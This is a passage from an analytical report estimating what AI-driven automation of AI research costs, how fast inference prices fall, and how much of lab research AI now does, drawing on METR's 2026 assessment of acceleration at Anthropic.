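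Converting this to dollars requires the cost of running a chip. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and that the largest centres are approaching a gigawatt. If a gigawatt supports 1.5 million H100-equivalents and the centre lasts five years, each H100-equivalent costs about $5,700 a year. Another assumption behind the table is that chips reach 10% of their rated arithmetic speed when they generate text.

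| | Run of 10^27 FLOP | Run of 10^30 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.9 trillion | 91 trillion |
| Training tokens | 58 trillion | 1,800 trillion |
| FLOP to generate a million tokens | 5.8 × 10^18 | 1.8 × 10^20 |
| Cost per million tokens | $11 | $345 |

These costs are this report's own calculations and exclude any profit margin. At 40% of rated speed, both would be a quarter as high, and the ratio between them would still be 32.

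Now suppose the $200 of inference for the eight-hour task buys about 18 million tokens from the smaller model, which succeeds 5% of the time. The larger model succeeds 95% of the time with the same number of tokens, but those tokens cost about $6,300. Adding the review and the occasional fallback brings the total to roughly $6,700, nearly three times what a person costs (own arithmetic). The larger run therefore adds the task to the technical share but not to the profitable share.

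Gundlach and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when its o3 model attempted ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at a high reasoning setting. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes such puzzles as trivially easy for people.

A smaller model that reasons for longer wouldn't usually do the task more cheaply. Under the exchange rate in *GATE*, it would need at least a thousand times as much inference to make up for a thousandfold difference in training compute, if the rate holds that far. The larger model costs only 32 times as much per token.

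### What weakens the square-root rule

A developer that expects to use a model heavily can train a smaller one on more data to make it cheaper to run. Twenty tokens per parameter gives roughly the best performance for a given amount of training compute. With 2,000 tokens per parameter, a 10^30 FLOP run would produce a model of 9 trillion parameters, a tenth as many as with 20. The smaller model would perform somewhat worse, and it would need 18,000 trillion training tokens, most of which the developer would probably have to generate.

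| Model from a 10^30 FLOP run | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter, present chips | $345 |
| 20 tokens per parameter, chips four years on | $70 |
| 2,000 tokens per parameter, present chips | $35 |
| 2,000 tokens per parameter, chips four years on | $7 |

The rows for later chips assume that performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI reports since 2023 (own arithmetic). With both changes, a model from the larger run would cost less per token than the balanced model from the smaller run costs on present chips ($11). Better chips alone would take almost nine years to offset the 32-fold increase.

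Sparse models, also known as mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token. Training and inference costs depend mainly on the number of these active parameters, so a developer can add parameters without paying much more for either, and can trade some of the benefit for fewer active parameters. Among the open-weight models that Gundlach and colleagues studied, sparse ones offered much of the best performance for the money at moderate and high cost, while dense ones were more economical at the lowest accuracy. The comparison can't isolate the effect of sparsity, because the sparse models were often newer and had other improvements.

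A developer can also use a large model to produce training data for a small one, a method known as distillation. The large model then serves mainly as a teacher, and agents run on the small one, which is cheaper. Distillation may be the biggest exception to the square-root rule, but only for tasks on which the small model matches its teacher. It also makes it harder to say how much training compute the small model needs, since that model depends on a training run far larger than its own. For the forecast, it seems best to count the teacher's run as well, because otherwise the small model would appear to need very little compute.

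But longer reasoning raises costs. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a comparison of what models spend on different benchmarks, finds that hidden reasoning accounts for a median of 94.7% of inference cost in runs that use it. It also finds that raising the effort setting often improves accuracy only slightly. Harder tasks may still require longer reasoning. An Epoch AI essay on inference costs points out that such tasks often take more steps, and that training by trial and error makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs.

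A model's list price per token is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a finished task. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study of 336 comparisons between models on particular tasks. In about a third of them, the model with the lower list price cost more for the task.

### How fast prices are falling

In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price per token for models that reached a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year.

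Token prices don't account for the growing number of tokens that models use. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied prices by tokens used to get the cost of running whole benchmarks in mathematics, science and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best models available at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because those models were larger and reasoned for longer.

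These two trends are compatible because the price of a given level of performance falls sharply each year, while the price of the best available performance rises. The rising price matters for tasks that AI has only just become able to do. The falling price affects how long automating those tasks remains unprofitable afterwards.

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the lowest price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 13 a year across five benchmarks. In early 2025, a version of o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by a factor of 75 a year. Two years later, they were falling by a factor of 4.7 a year.

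Benchmarks probably make these trends look better than they are. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the full report warns that developers may train models for particular tests, that a good score isn't the same as useful work, and that real users don't keep switching to the cheapest model.

Zhu (2026) finds a much slower decline in *The Price of Intelligence*. He matched about 21,000 posted prices with an estimate of each model's capability. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that were more capable than existing ones at about the same price. Half of it occurred in two months, and there was none from January to July 2026.

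Zhu's rate depends on how he measures capability, and ranges from 29% to 59% a year across his main methods. When he removed six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated price decline was slower.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study holds constant and which models' prices it tracks. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu tracks the whole range of models on sale. This difference doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because even the lowest price among models in the top quarter of Zhu's capability scale fell by a factor of only 2.3 a year. His scale also combines dozens of benchmarks, so doing very well on one exam raises a cheap model's score less.

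| Study | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a given benchmark score | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13 times |
| Zhu | Posted price per token at constant capability | 1.7 times |
| Zhu | Price per completed task at constant capability | Neither a fall nor a rise established |

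The last row is the closest to what the profit test requires, but it is the least informative. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used per task, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. His data include only 14 of the 87 models that made up Epoch AI's cheapest options, so he can't test the 13-fold decline either. His results are therefore not evidence that the price of finished work has stopped falling.

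*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a set of questions on analog circuits, shows that the median cost of finished work can fall even while the cost of each task rises. Among questions that both older and recent models answered with full credit, the median cost of a full-credit answer fell from 5.2 to 3.9 cents because cheaper models became able to answer them. The cost within each question rose because answers grew longer faster than tokens became cheaper. Higher accuracy also cost more. A score of about 88% cost less than $3 for 150 answers, a score of about 95% cost $8, and gaining the last 3.5 points to reach the top score cost another $20.

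Automating the eight-hour task becomes profitable only once the cost of inference on the larger model falls from $6,300 to below $1,980, a factor of 3.2. That would take about five months if prices fall by a factor of 13 a year, nine months if they fall by a factor of 5, and more than two years at Zhu's rate (own arithmetic). The assumed price trend can therefore determine whether a task becomes profitable within the year the forecast allows for adaptation.

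Even the slower published rates of price decline may be too fast for this forecast. Part of the fall in prices comes from competition, which reduces the margin in the price but not what a laboratory spends to run its own model. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, which would explain the steep early drop. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms, which the forecast excludes because it holds algorithms at their 2026 level. The rest of the decline comes mostly from better chips, along with whatever developers can still gain from distillation and smaller models with known methods.

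### AI bills beside human bills

The price studies measure only the AI's cost, but they suggest that on short tasks inference is cheap compared with a researcher's time. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) gives an average of $3.69 per task for Claude Fable 5.1 on a set of benchmarks, up from $3.14 for its predecessor despite a cut in one of its charges. At $300 an hour, $3.69 pays for 44 seconds of a researcher's time, and five minutes of review would cost $25 (own arithmetic), far more than producing the answer.

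Inference costs don't obviously prevent larger research projects from being automated at a profit either. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, each agent used less than $1,500 of model time on a question the human authors had spent months on. Even with rented chips added, the total was probably far less than those months of work cost. But neither paper was acceptable, so the agents saved the authors nothing, and with a success rate near zero, automation would be unprofitable at any price.

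To measure a success rate for open-ended research, a larger study would have to give the same tasks to agents and to paid researchers, record how long people spent on review and repairs, and have experts judge both sets of results without knowing which was which.

### What compute is worth to a laboratory

So far the test has valued inference at its market price. But when a laboratory is short of chips, running agents also leaves fewer chips for experiments. Inference Magazine argued around the start of 2025 that compute for experiments is the bottleneck in AI research. If so, it would not be worth running even one copy of an AI researcher whose ideas were no better than those of the best people, since each copy would take chips from experiments on ideas that people already have.

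The argument works best for AI that proposes ideas. It is weaker for an agent that writes the code for an experiment someone has already chosen, because the experiment may not happen without the code. The argument also relies on the magazine's guess, which it admitted was extremely rough, that laboratories use about 60% of their compute to serve customers and 10% for experiments. By Epoch AI's estimates, about 60% of Anthropic's combined spending on R&D and inference in 2025 went to R&D and 40% to inference (own arithmetic).

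An example shows how much the choice matters. Inference Magazine quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who guessed that ten times the compute might make work on Google's Gemini models five times faster. If the same relationship holds for small changes, 1% more compute makes research about 0.7% faster. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory spends $4 billion a year on R&D compute and $2 billion on research staff, and values a year of progress at $20 billion. One per cent of its compute costs $40 million and yields progress worth $140 million, or $3.50 for each dollar spent on compute.

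The agent's $200 of inference now costs the laboratory $700 in experiments it can't run. At a 50% success rate, automating the task is still profitable, but the saving falls from $700 to $200.

But the same reasoning applies to researchers' time. If 1% more staff time makes research 0.3% faster, a dollar of pay is worth $3 to the laboratory. Inference and review then cost $1,600 in total, against an expected benefit of $3,600 at a 50% success rate and $1,440 at 20% (own arithmetic). Automating the task is therefore profitable at 50% but not at 20%, the same result as at market prices. Forecasters will underestimate profitable automation if they revalue compute but keep researchers at their wage, and overestimate it if they revalue only researchers' time.

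These differences between value and price can persist only if laboratories can't buy all the compute they want. A laboratory that could buy unlimited chips would keep buying until another dollar of compute was worth only a dollar to it. The Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026) reported in July that the best AI chips had sold out through 2026, so scarcity probably raises their value above their price for now.

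When other work has to wait for a task, finishing it sooner can matter more than the cost of wages and compute. In the hypothetical laboratory, delaying all research by an hour costs $2.3 million (own arithmetic). If an agent could shorten a task that held everyone up, it would be worth spending many times a researcher's wage to run it. But few tasks hold up a whole laboratory, and an agent that tries and fails delays the person who takes over.

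The value of compute also depends on how many tasks AI already does. In Tadepalli's model, a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips for running AI researchers, so automating more tasks leaves fewer chips for each. If the chips can do the work of three times as many researchers as the laboratory employs, extending AI beyond 75% of tasks adds nothing to research output. Each task might still pass the profit test on its own at market prices, so the profitable share can be much larger than the share a laboratory would choose to automate all at once.

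### Whether the training run has to be repaid

The profit test also leaves out the cost of training the model. This omission hardly matters at 10^27 FLOP, but at 10^30 FLOP the training cost could outweigh everything else in the test.

A 10^30 FLOP training run needs about 83 million H100-years if the chips run at 40% of their rated speed, which is realistic for training. At present chip prices ($5,700 per chip per year), the run costs about $470 billion. A 10^27 FLOP run costs about $470 million (own arithmetic). Neither figure includes the experiments and failed attempts that come before the final run.

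The payroll estimate relies on less direct evidence. Epoch AI reports revenue of about $14 million per employee at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI. At those ratios, a laboratory with $50 billion in yearly revenue would employ between 3,600 and 7,700 people. If half of them do research and each costs $600,000 a year, or $300 an hour, the research payroll is between $1.1 billion and $2.3 billion a year. The smaller training run costs less than half of one year's research payroll, and the larger one costs more than 200 years' worth (own arithmetic).

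No laboratory would spend $470 billion to save on wages like these. Even if research accounted for only 5% of the model's use and customers for the rest, research's share of the cost would still be over $23 billion. For the smaller run, 5% of the cost would be about $23 million, or at most 2% of payroll (own arithmetic).

The case for ignoring training cost is that the laboratory has already spent the money when it decides who should do a task, and can't recover it by declining to use the model. If an agent costs $1,700 and a person costs $2,400, using the agent saves $700, however much the laboratory paid for training.

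However, Inference Magazine points out that a laboratory must recover the cost of training and experiments from its margins on inference. If customers won't pay enough and faster research isn't worth enough to cover that cost, a 10^30 FLOP model may never be trained, and its potential savings would not be realized.

Both arguments are right, but they apply to different questions. The forecast is about what a system could do profitably if a laboratory had trained it with a given number of FLOP, so the test for each task should exclude the cost of the training run. That cost belongs in the estimate of when, if ever, a laboratory will make such a run. Four more years of chip improvement at 49% a year would cut the cost of the $470 billion run to about $95 billion (own arithmetic).

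## Inferring the share from how much faster research goes

Laboratories rarely publish the success rates, review times and inference bills needed for the profit test. The overall pace of research is easier to observe, so a forecaster can also infer the share from that. If research goes twice as fast with AI as without it, AI must be doing a good part of the work, and the forecaster can compare the inferred share with ratings such as Epoch AI's. This method gives the observed share, because only work that AI is actually doing can make research faster.

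### Amdahl's law

The simplest version comes from computing. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that they can work on at the same time. Much the same is true of a laboratory. Suppose a project takes 100 days without AI, and AI cuts the time for a share f of the work to almost nothing. People still need 100 × (1 − f) days for the rest, so the speed-up S is

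S = 1/(1 − f)

and therefore

f = 1 − 1/S

A speed-up of 1.5 implies that AI has taken over 33% of the work, a speed-up of 2 implies 50%, and a speed-up of 12 implies 92% (own arithmetic). Automating the last few tasks has a large effect on research speed, since going from 90% to 95% doubles it, just as going from 0% to 50% does.

The formula weights each task by the time it would take without AI, so the result is a share of hours, not of pay. It assumes that automated tasks take no time, that people do the remaining tasks no faster than before, that more output on automated tasks can't make up for less on the others, and that the pace of research depends only on staff time.

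### Relaxing the assumptions

AI often helps with a task without taking it over. If it makes a share f of the work k times faster, then

S = 1/(1 − f + f/k)

A speed-up of 2 implies that AI helps with 67% of the work when k is 4, and with 100% when k is 2. In the second case, AI halves the time for every task while people still take part in all of them, so a laboratory could double its speed without fully automating any task.

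Tasks can also partly replace one another. A researcher who can code an idea in minutes may try ten ideas instead of spending a week deciding which is best. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a researcher at Anthropic who told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If staff divide their time so as to get the most research done, then

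S = [(1 − f) + f × k^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0, no task can substitute for another, and the formula reduces to the previous one. At σ = 1, it becomes S = k^f. At σ = 0.5, if AI's tasks take almost no time, it reduces to S = 1/(1 − f)², so a speed-up of 2 implies a share of only 29%.

Limited compute for experiments pushes the estimate the other way. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing about code output at Anthropic, cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety:

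S = L^0.55 × K^0.45

where L is the speed-up of staff work and K is the factor by which compute increases. With compute unchanged, staff work has to go 3.5 times faster for research to go twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, that means AI does 72% of the staff work.

Greenblatt's formula still lets faster staff make up for scarce compute without limit. A stricter version treats the time spent waiting for experiments as fixed. If that wait takes up 40% of a project, research would go only 2.5 times faster even if staff did everything else instantly.

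The table gives the share of work that AI does under each assumption, except in the second row, which gives the share that AI helps with. The last two rows give shares of staff work only (own arithmetic).

| Assumption | Speed-up of 1.5 | Speed-up of 2 | Speed-up of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's tasks take no time, and nothing can replace the rest (Amdahl's law) | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| AI makes its tasks four times faster | 44% | 67% | Impossible |
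| AI's tasks take no time, and tasks partly replace one another (σ = 0.5) | 18% | 29% | 71% |
| AI's tasks take no time, and research depends on staff and compute as in Greenblatt's formula | 52% | 72% | 99% |
| AI's tasks take no time, and experiments take 40% of each project | 56% | 83% | Impossible |

A doubling of research speed could therefore mean that AI has automated anything from under a third to over four-fifths of the work, even if the forecaster knows the speed-up exactly. In practice nobody knows it exactly, and measurements based on single tasks, code output, staff surveys and the progress of finished models differ widely.

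### Trials on single tasks

A randomised trial gives the cleanest measurement, but only of the tasks in the trial. METR ran one in early 2025. According to the abstract, which appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

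The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%, a speed-up of 0.84 (own arithmetic). Amdahl's law would give a negative share for this speed-up, which is impossible. The law doesn't account for the time developers can lose writing prompts and fixing bad output.

The tools are now far out of date, so the 19% figure has little bearing on a forecast made in late 2026. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened still matters, because much of the later evidence is people's estimates of their own productivity.

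METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools. In February 2026, it reported some evidence of a speed-up in the raw results but called the data very weak evidence of its size (METR, 2026). It had reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part and which tasks they were willing to do. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made their reported times unreliable. A developer who supervises three agents for an hour may record an hour on each of three tasks, and the trial would then miss most of the gain. After talking with participants, METR thought AI was probably helping them more than it had a year earlier.

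### Code output and what it is worth

Code output is much easier to measure than time saved, but He and colleagues (July 2026) and Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) find far larger gains in code than in software releases. Amdahl's law is one possible explanation. If writing code takes a quarter of the work behind a release and becomes three times as fast, releases come only 1.2 times as fast (own arithmetic). Developers may also be writing more code that adds little.

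Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa tried to work out the implied "researcher uplift", his term for how much faster a researcher would have to work at everything to get the same benefit. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code, that AI gives no help with the other half, and that staff divide their time sensibly.

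At σ = 1, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Uplift is almost the same at other values of σ, as the following figures from his model show (own arithmetic).

| σ | Coding speed per hour | Time now spent on code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times faster | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times faster | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times faster | 83% | 2.9 |

The answer is stable because researchers change how they spend their time. If more code can't easily replace other work, they spend more time on that work, so an eightfold increase in code requires an enormous gain in coding speed. If code can easily replace other work, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller gain is enough. Applying Amdahl's law to an uplift of 2.8 would give a share of 65%, although AI helps with only half the work in this model.

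With σ at zero, code output could at most double, so Kwa concludes that code and other research work must be able to partly replace each other. One reader of his note instead argued from the same figures that, if code is a poor replacement for thinking, the eightfold increase in code suggests staff are writing more of it than is useful.

Kwa takes this possibility seriously and describes colleagues at METR generating code they would never have bothered to write by hand. AI-written code may also be longer. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with it. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83, near the middle of that range, reduces it to 4.4 and the uplift to about 2.1.

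Nate Rush, commenting on a draft, thought AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same function and that about half of the resulting code might have very little value. If so, useful code increased by a factor of about 2.7, giving an uplift of 1.6 (own arithmetic). Others pointed out that much of Anthropic's new code is for products, not research. A software developer reported that AI let his company test product ideas faster, but that the company found good ones about as often as before.

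Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter, and then 8 times. Kwa's best reply is that longer code probably doesn't explain most of the later rise, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period and his impression is that newer models aren't much wordier. This doesn't answer the objection that much of the code is of little use. Kwa himself estimates the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5, and says that others at METR disagree.

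One commenter suggested asking an AI to delete every unnecessary line from large samples of human-written and AI-written code, without changing what the programs do, and comparing how much remains. This would measure how much longer AI's code is. Someone who knew the research would still have to judge whether a program was worth writing.

An uplift of 2.8 also translates into a smaller company-wide speed-up, 1.8 by Greenblatt's formula, because research needs compute as well as staff. Kwa uses this difference to explain how his estimate could be compatible with Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI had fallen well short of doubling its overall pace.

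### What staff report about themselves

Anthropic has also asked its employees how much AI helps them and has published some of the answers in system cards, which describe each new model's abilities and risks. In one survey, quoted in *wunan's shortform*, heavy users reported a median gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. The gap suggests that a few people gave very high figures.

In May 2026 METR criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6. It thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and people are bad at answering such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low, citing other evidence that the model couldn't do research in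 key areas.

The largest figure comes from informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack, where staff voted with emoji reactions. According to The Indian Express, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated in October 2026 that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which saw the polls while assessing the company, considered them very weak evidence.

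Amdahl's law would convert a 12-fold productivity gain into an automated share of 92%, but only by assuming that AI does most tasks with no human time and gives no help with the rest. Using it here would be wrong even if every employee had answered accurately. If AI made every task 12 times faster and a person still took part in each one, staff would also be 12 times as productive, but the fully automated share would be zero.

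Averages of this kind can also mislead. If nine people work 3 times faster and a tenth works 93 times faster, the average gain is 12, but the total time they need for their old workload falls only by a factor of 3.3 (own arithmetic). Staff may also count work they would not have done without AI.

Overconfidence probably explains less of the gap. Developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and correcting for the same error would only lower the 12-fold estimate to 8. Converting individual speedups into a company-wide one lowers it more. Under Greenblatt's formula, staff who really worked 12 times faster would speed up the company's research by a factor of about 4 (own arithmetic).

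### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most extensive outside evidence on a whole laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. The data METR saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, the efficiency of algorithms, headcount, staff surveys, code output and spending on agents, according to METR's own list, quoted on the blog thezvi. METR didn't try the unreleased models itself.

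METR concluded that, for well-specified tasks, the pace at which Anthropic's models improve had probably about doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Not everyone on its team agreed, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose for Anthropic's models before and after October 2025, and found that it rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's comparison of the past year's benchmark progress with progress from October 2023 to October 2025.

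The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed spread of task difficulty. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave a lower estimate of 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

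If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. The index could also overstate progress on open-ended research, because it measures tasks with answers that are easy to check.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A laboratory can progress faster for reasons other than AI doing research. METR was confident that the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute, was not the cause, but one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. METR thought that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, which it called a guess. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI.

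If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in research speed from 1 to 2, AI alone makes research 1.8 times faster, and Amdahl's law gives a share of 44% instead of 50% (own arithmetic). But Anthropic's staff already had AI tools during the comparison period, which ran until October 2025. If those tools had made research 1.1 times faster, the speed-up relative to having no AI would be about 2, and the share would rise to 49%.

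A doubling in the index's growth rate need not mean a doubling in the speed of research, because models improve partly through larger training runs and partly through better methods. Suppose each accounted for half of the index's growth before October 2025. If AI raises total growth by a factor of 1.8 and the contribution from larger runs stays the same, the contribution from research has to rise by a factor of 2.6. Amdahl's law then gives an automated share of 62% (own arithmetic). This simple split may be wrong, since better methods can also make larger runs more useful.

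In interviews, staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, which suggests that little of the gain came from full automation. An Associated Press report carried by KSL quotes METR's judgement that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though staff saw signs that this could change soon.

### What the public cannot check

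Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, and METR writes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, which would help most in separating the effect of research from that of compute. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

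Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions also let the company with the best data decide how much of it forecasters can use.

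METR took no payment for the work, though it used free tokens from Anthropic. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between improving capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny. None of this suggests that the estimate of 2 is biased in a particular direction, but a second assessment by a different group would be very useful.

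### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's published figures rose during 2026, but most stayed below METR's.

| Source | Estimated acceleration | Share under Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview system card, April 2026 | Well short of 2, counting only the effect of AI | Well short of 50% |
| Public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 | Less than 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 | At least 33% |
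| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | 41% |
| METR, growth of the capability index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 47% (33% to 64%) |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | 50% (23% to 67%) |

The shares are this report's own calculations, and they would overstate AI's contribution if other causes also sped up research. The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from thezvi, and the one for Haiku 5.5 comes from Infobae. METR attributed the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 to newer models that Anthropic had not released, so anyone who tracks only public models will be late to notice a change in pace.

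The difference between what Anthropic knew and what it published is clearer in the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, though the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. According to KSL, METR told readers that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

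In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Because that threshold is close to a doubling, the difference between speedups of 1.7 and 2 matters a great deal, even though it changes the share under Amdahl's law by only 9 percentage points.

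McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress in the coming weeks, but the analysis does not seem to have appeared by mid-November.

### From a doubling to a share

If AI's contribution is 1.8, the assumptions in the first table give shares between 25% and 74% (own arithmetic). The low figure comes from assuming that tasks can partly substitute for one another, and the high figure from assuming that experiments take 40% of each project. To narrow this range much, a forecaster would need to know how long projects wait for experiments, and how far extra code and trials make up for a shortage of good ideas. Better data on Anthropic's pace would not help much.

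Anthropic's ratings of its own work offer a rough check. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads takes a fifth of the staff time it used to, and 10% goes no faster. If AI makes the remaining 64% twice as fast, staff work speeds up by a factor of 2.1. If it makes that work only 1.25 times as fast, the factor is 1.5 (own arithmetic). Both factors are compatible with METR's range, so the ratings are consistent with the observed pace. Most of the uncertainty comes from the work on which AI collaborates with people, where a single rating covers both small and large time savings.

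A modest speed-up doesn't rule out a very high share either. If experiments take 40% of each project's time, automating 95% of staff work makes research only 2.3 times faster (own arithmetic). A laboratory could therefore automate nearly everything its staff do while its models improve at a pace that METR considers possible at Anthropic today.

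## Measuring training compute and how far it can grow

A laboratory's speed-up today reflects its current models. Training compute is the measure of model size used here to forecast what larger models could do. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from a model's parameters and data, or from the chips used to train it.

### Estimating one run

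By the same rule of thumb as in the profit test, a model with N parameters and D training tokens needs

C = 6 × N × D

Meta disclosed that Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its training compute.

The estimate from hardware is

C = chips × time × rated speed × utilisation

where utilisation is the fraction of rated speed that the chips reach in practice. Meta also reported about 31 million hours of H100 time, or 3,500 chip-years. At 3 × 10^22 FLOP per chip-year and 40% utilisation, that comes to 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP (own arithmetic). The two results differ by only about 10%.

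Such agreement is unusual because outsiders have to guess most of the inputs for a closed model. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reports that the largest Nvidia clusters of 2025 had over 100,000 H100s, and that frontier training runs had settled at around two months. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips would deliver 2 × 10^26 FLOP in two months. Two months at 30% would give 1.5 × 10^26, and four months at 50% would give 5 × 10^26 (own arithmetic). An estimate can therefore be wrong by a factor of three even when the size of the cluster is known exactly. That is about a sixth of the distance from 10^27 to 10^30 on a logarithmic scale.

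| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | Outside estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and data that Meta disclosed |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | Outside estimate |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | About 10^27 | Speculation by Ryan Greenblatt |

The last figure is much less reliable than the others because Greenblatt inferred it from Anthropic's overall supply of compute, which Anthropic could have divided among projects in many ways. The figure is at least close to the long-run trend, which would put the largest training run of April 2026 at about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP if it continued from Grok 4 (own arithmetic).

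### What 10^28, 10^29 and 10^30 would take

Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. Most of this growth came from larger clusters, and less from longer runs and faster chips. Longer runs probably can't add much more, because a rival that starts later, with better chips and algorithms, may finish with a better model.

The table shows what a three-month training run of each size would need with current chips. It uses the same assumptions as the profit test: 40% utilisation, 1.5 million H100s and $38 billion per gigawatt, and 20 training tokens per parameter (own arithmetic).

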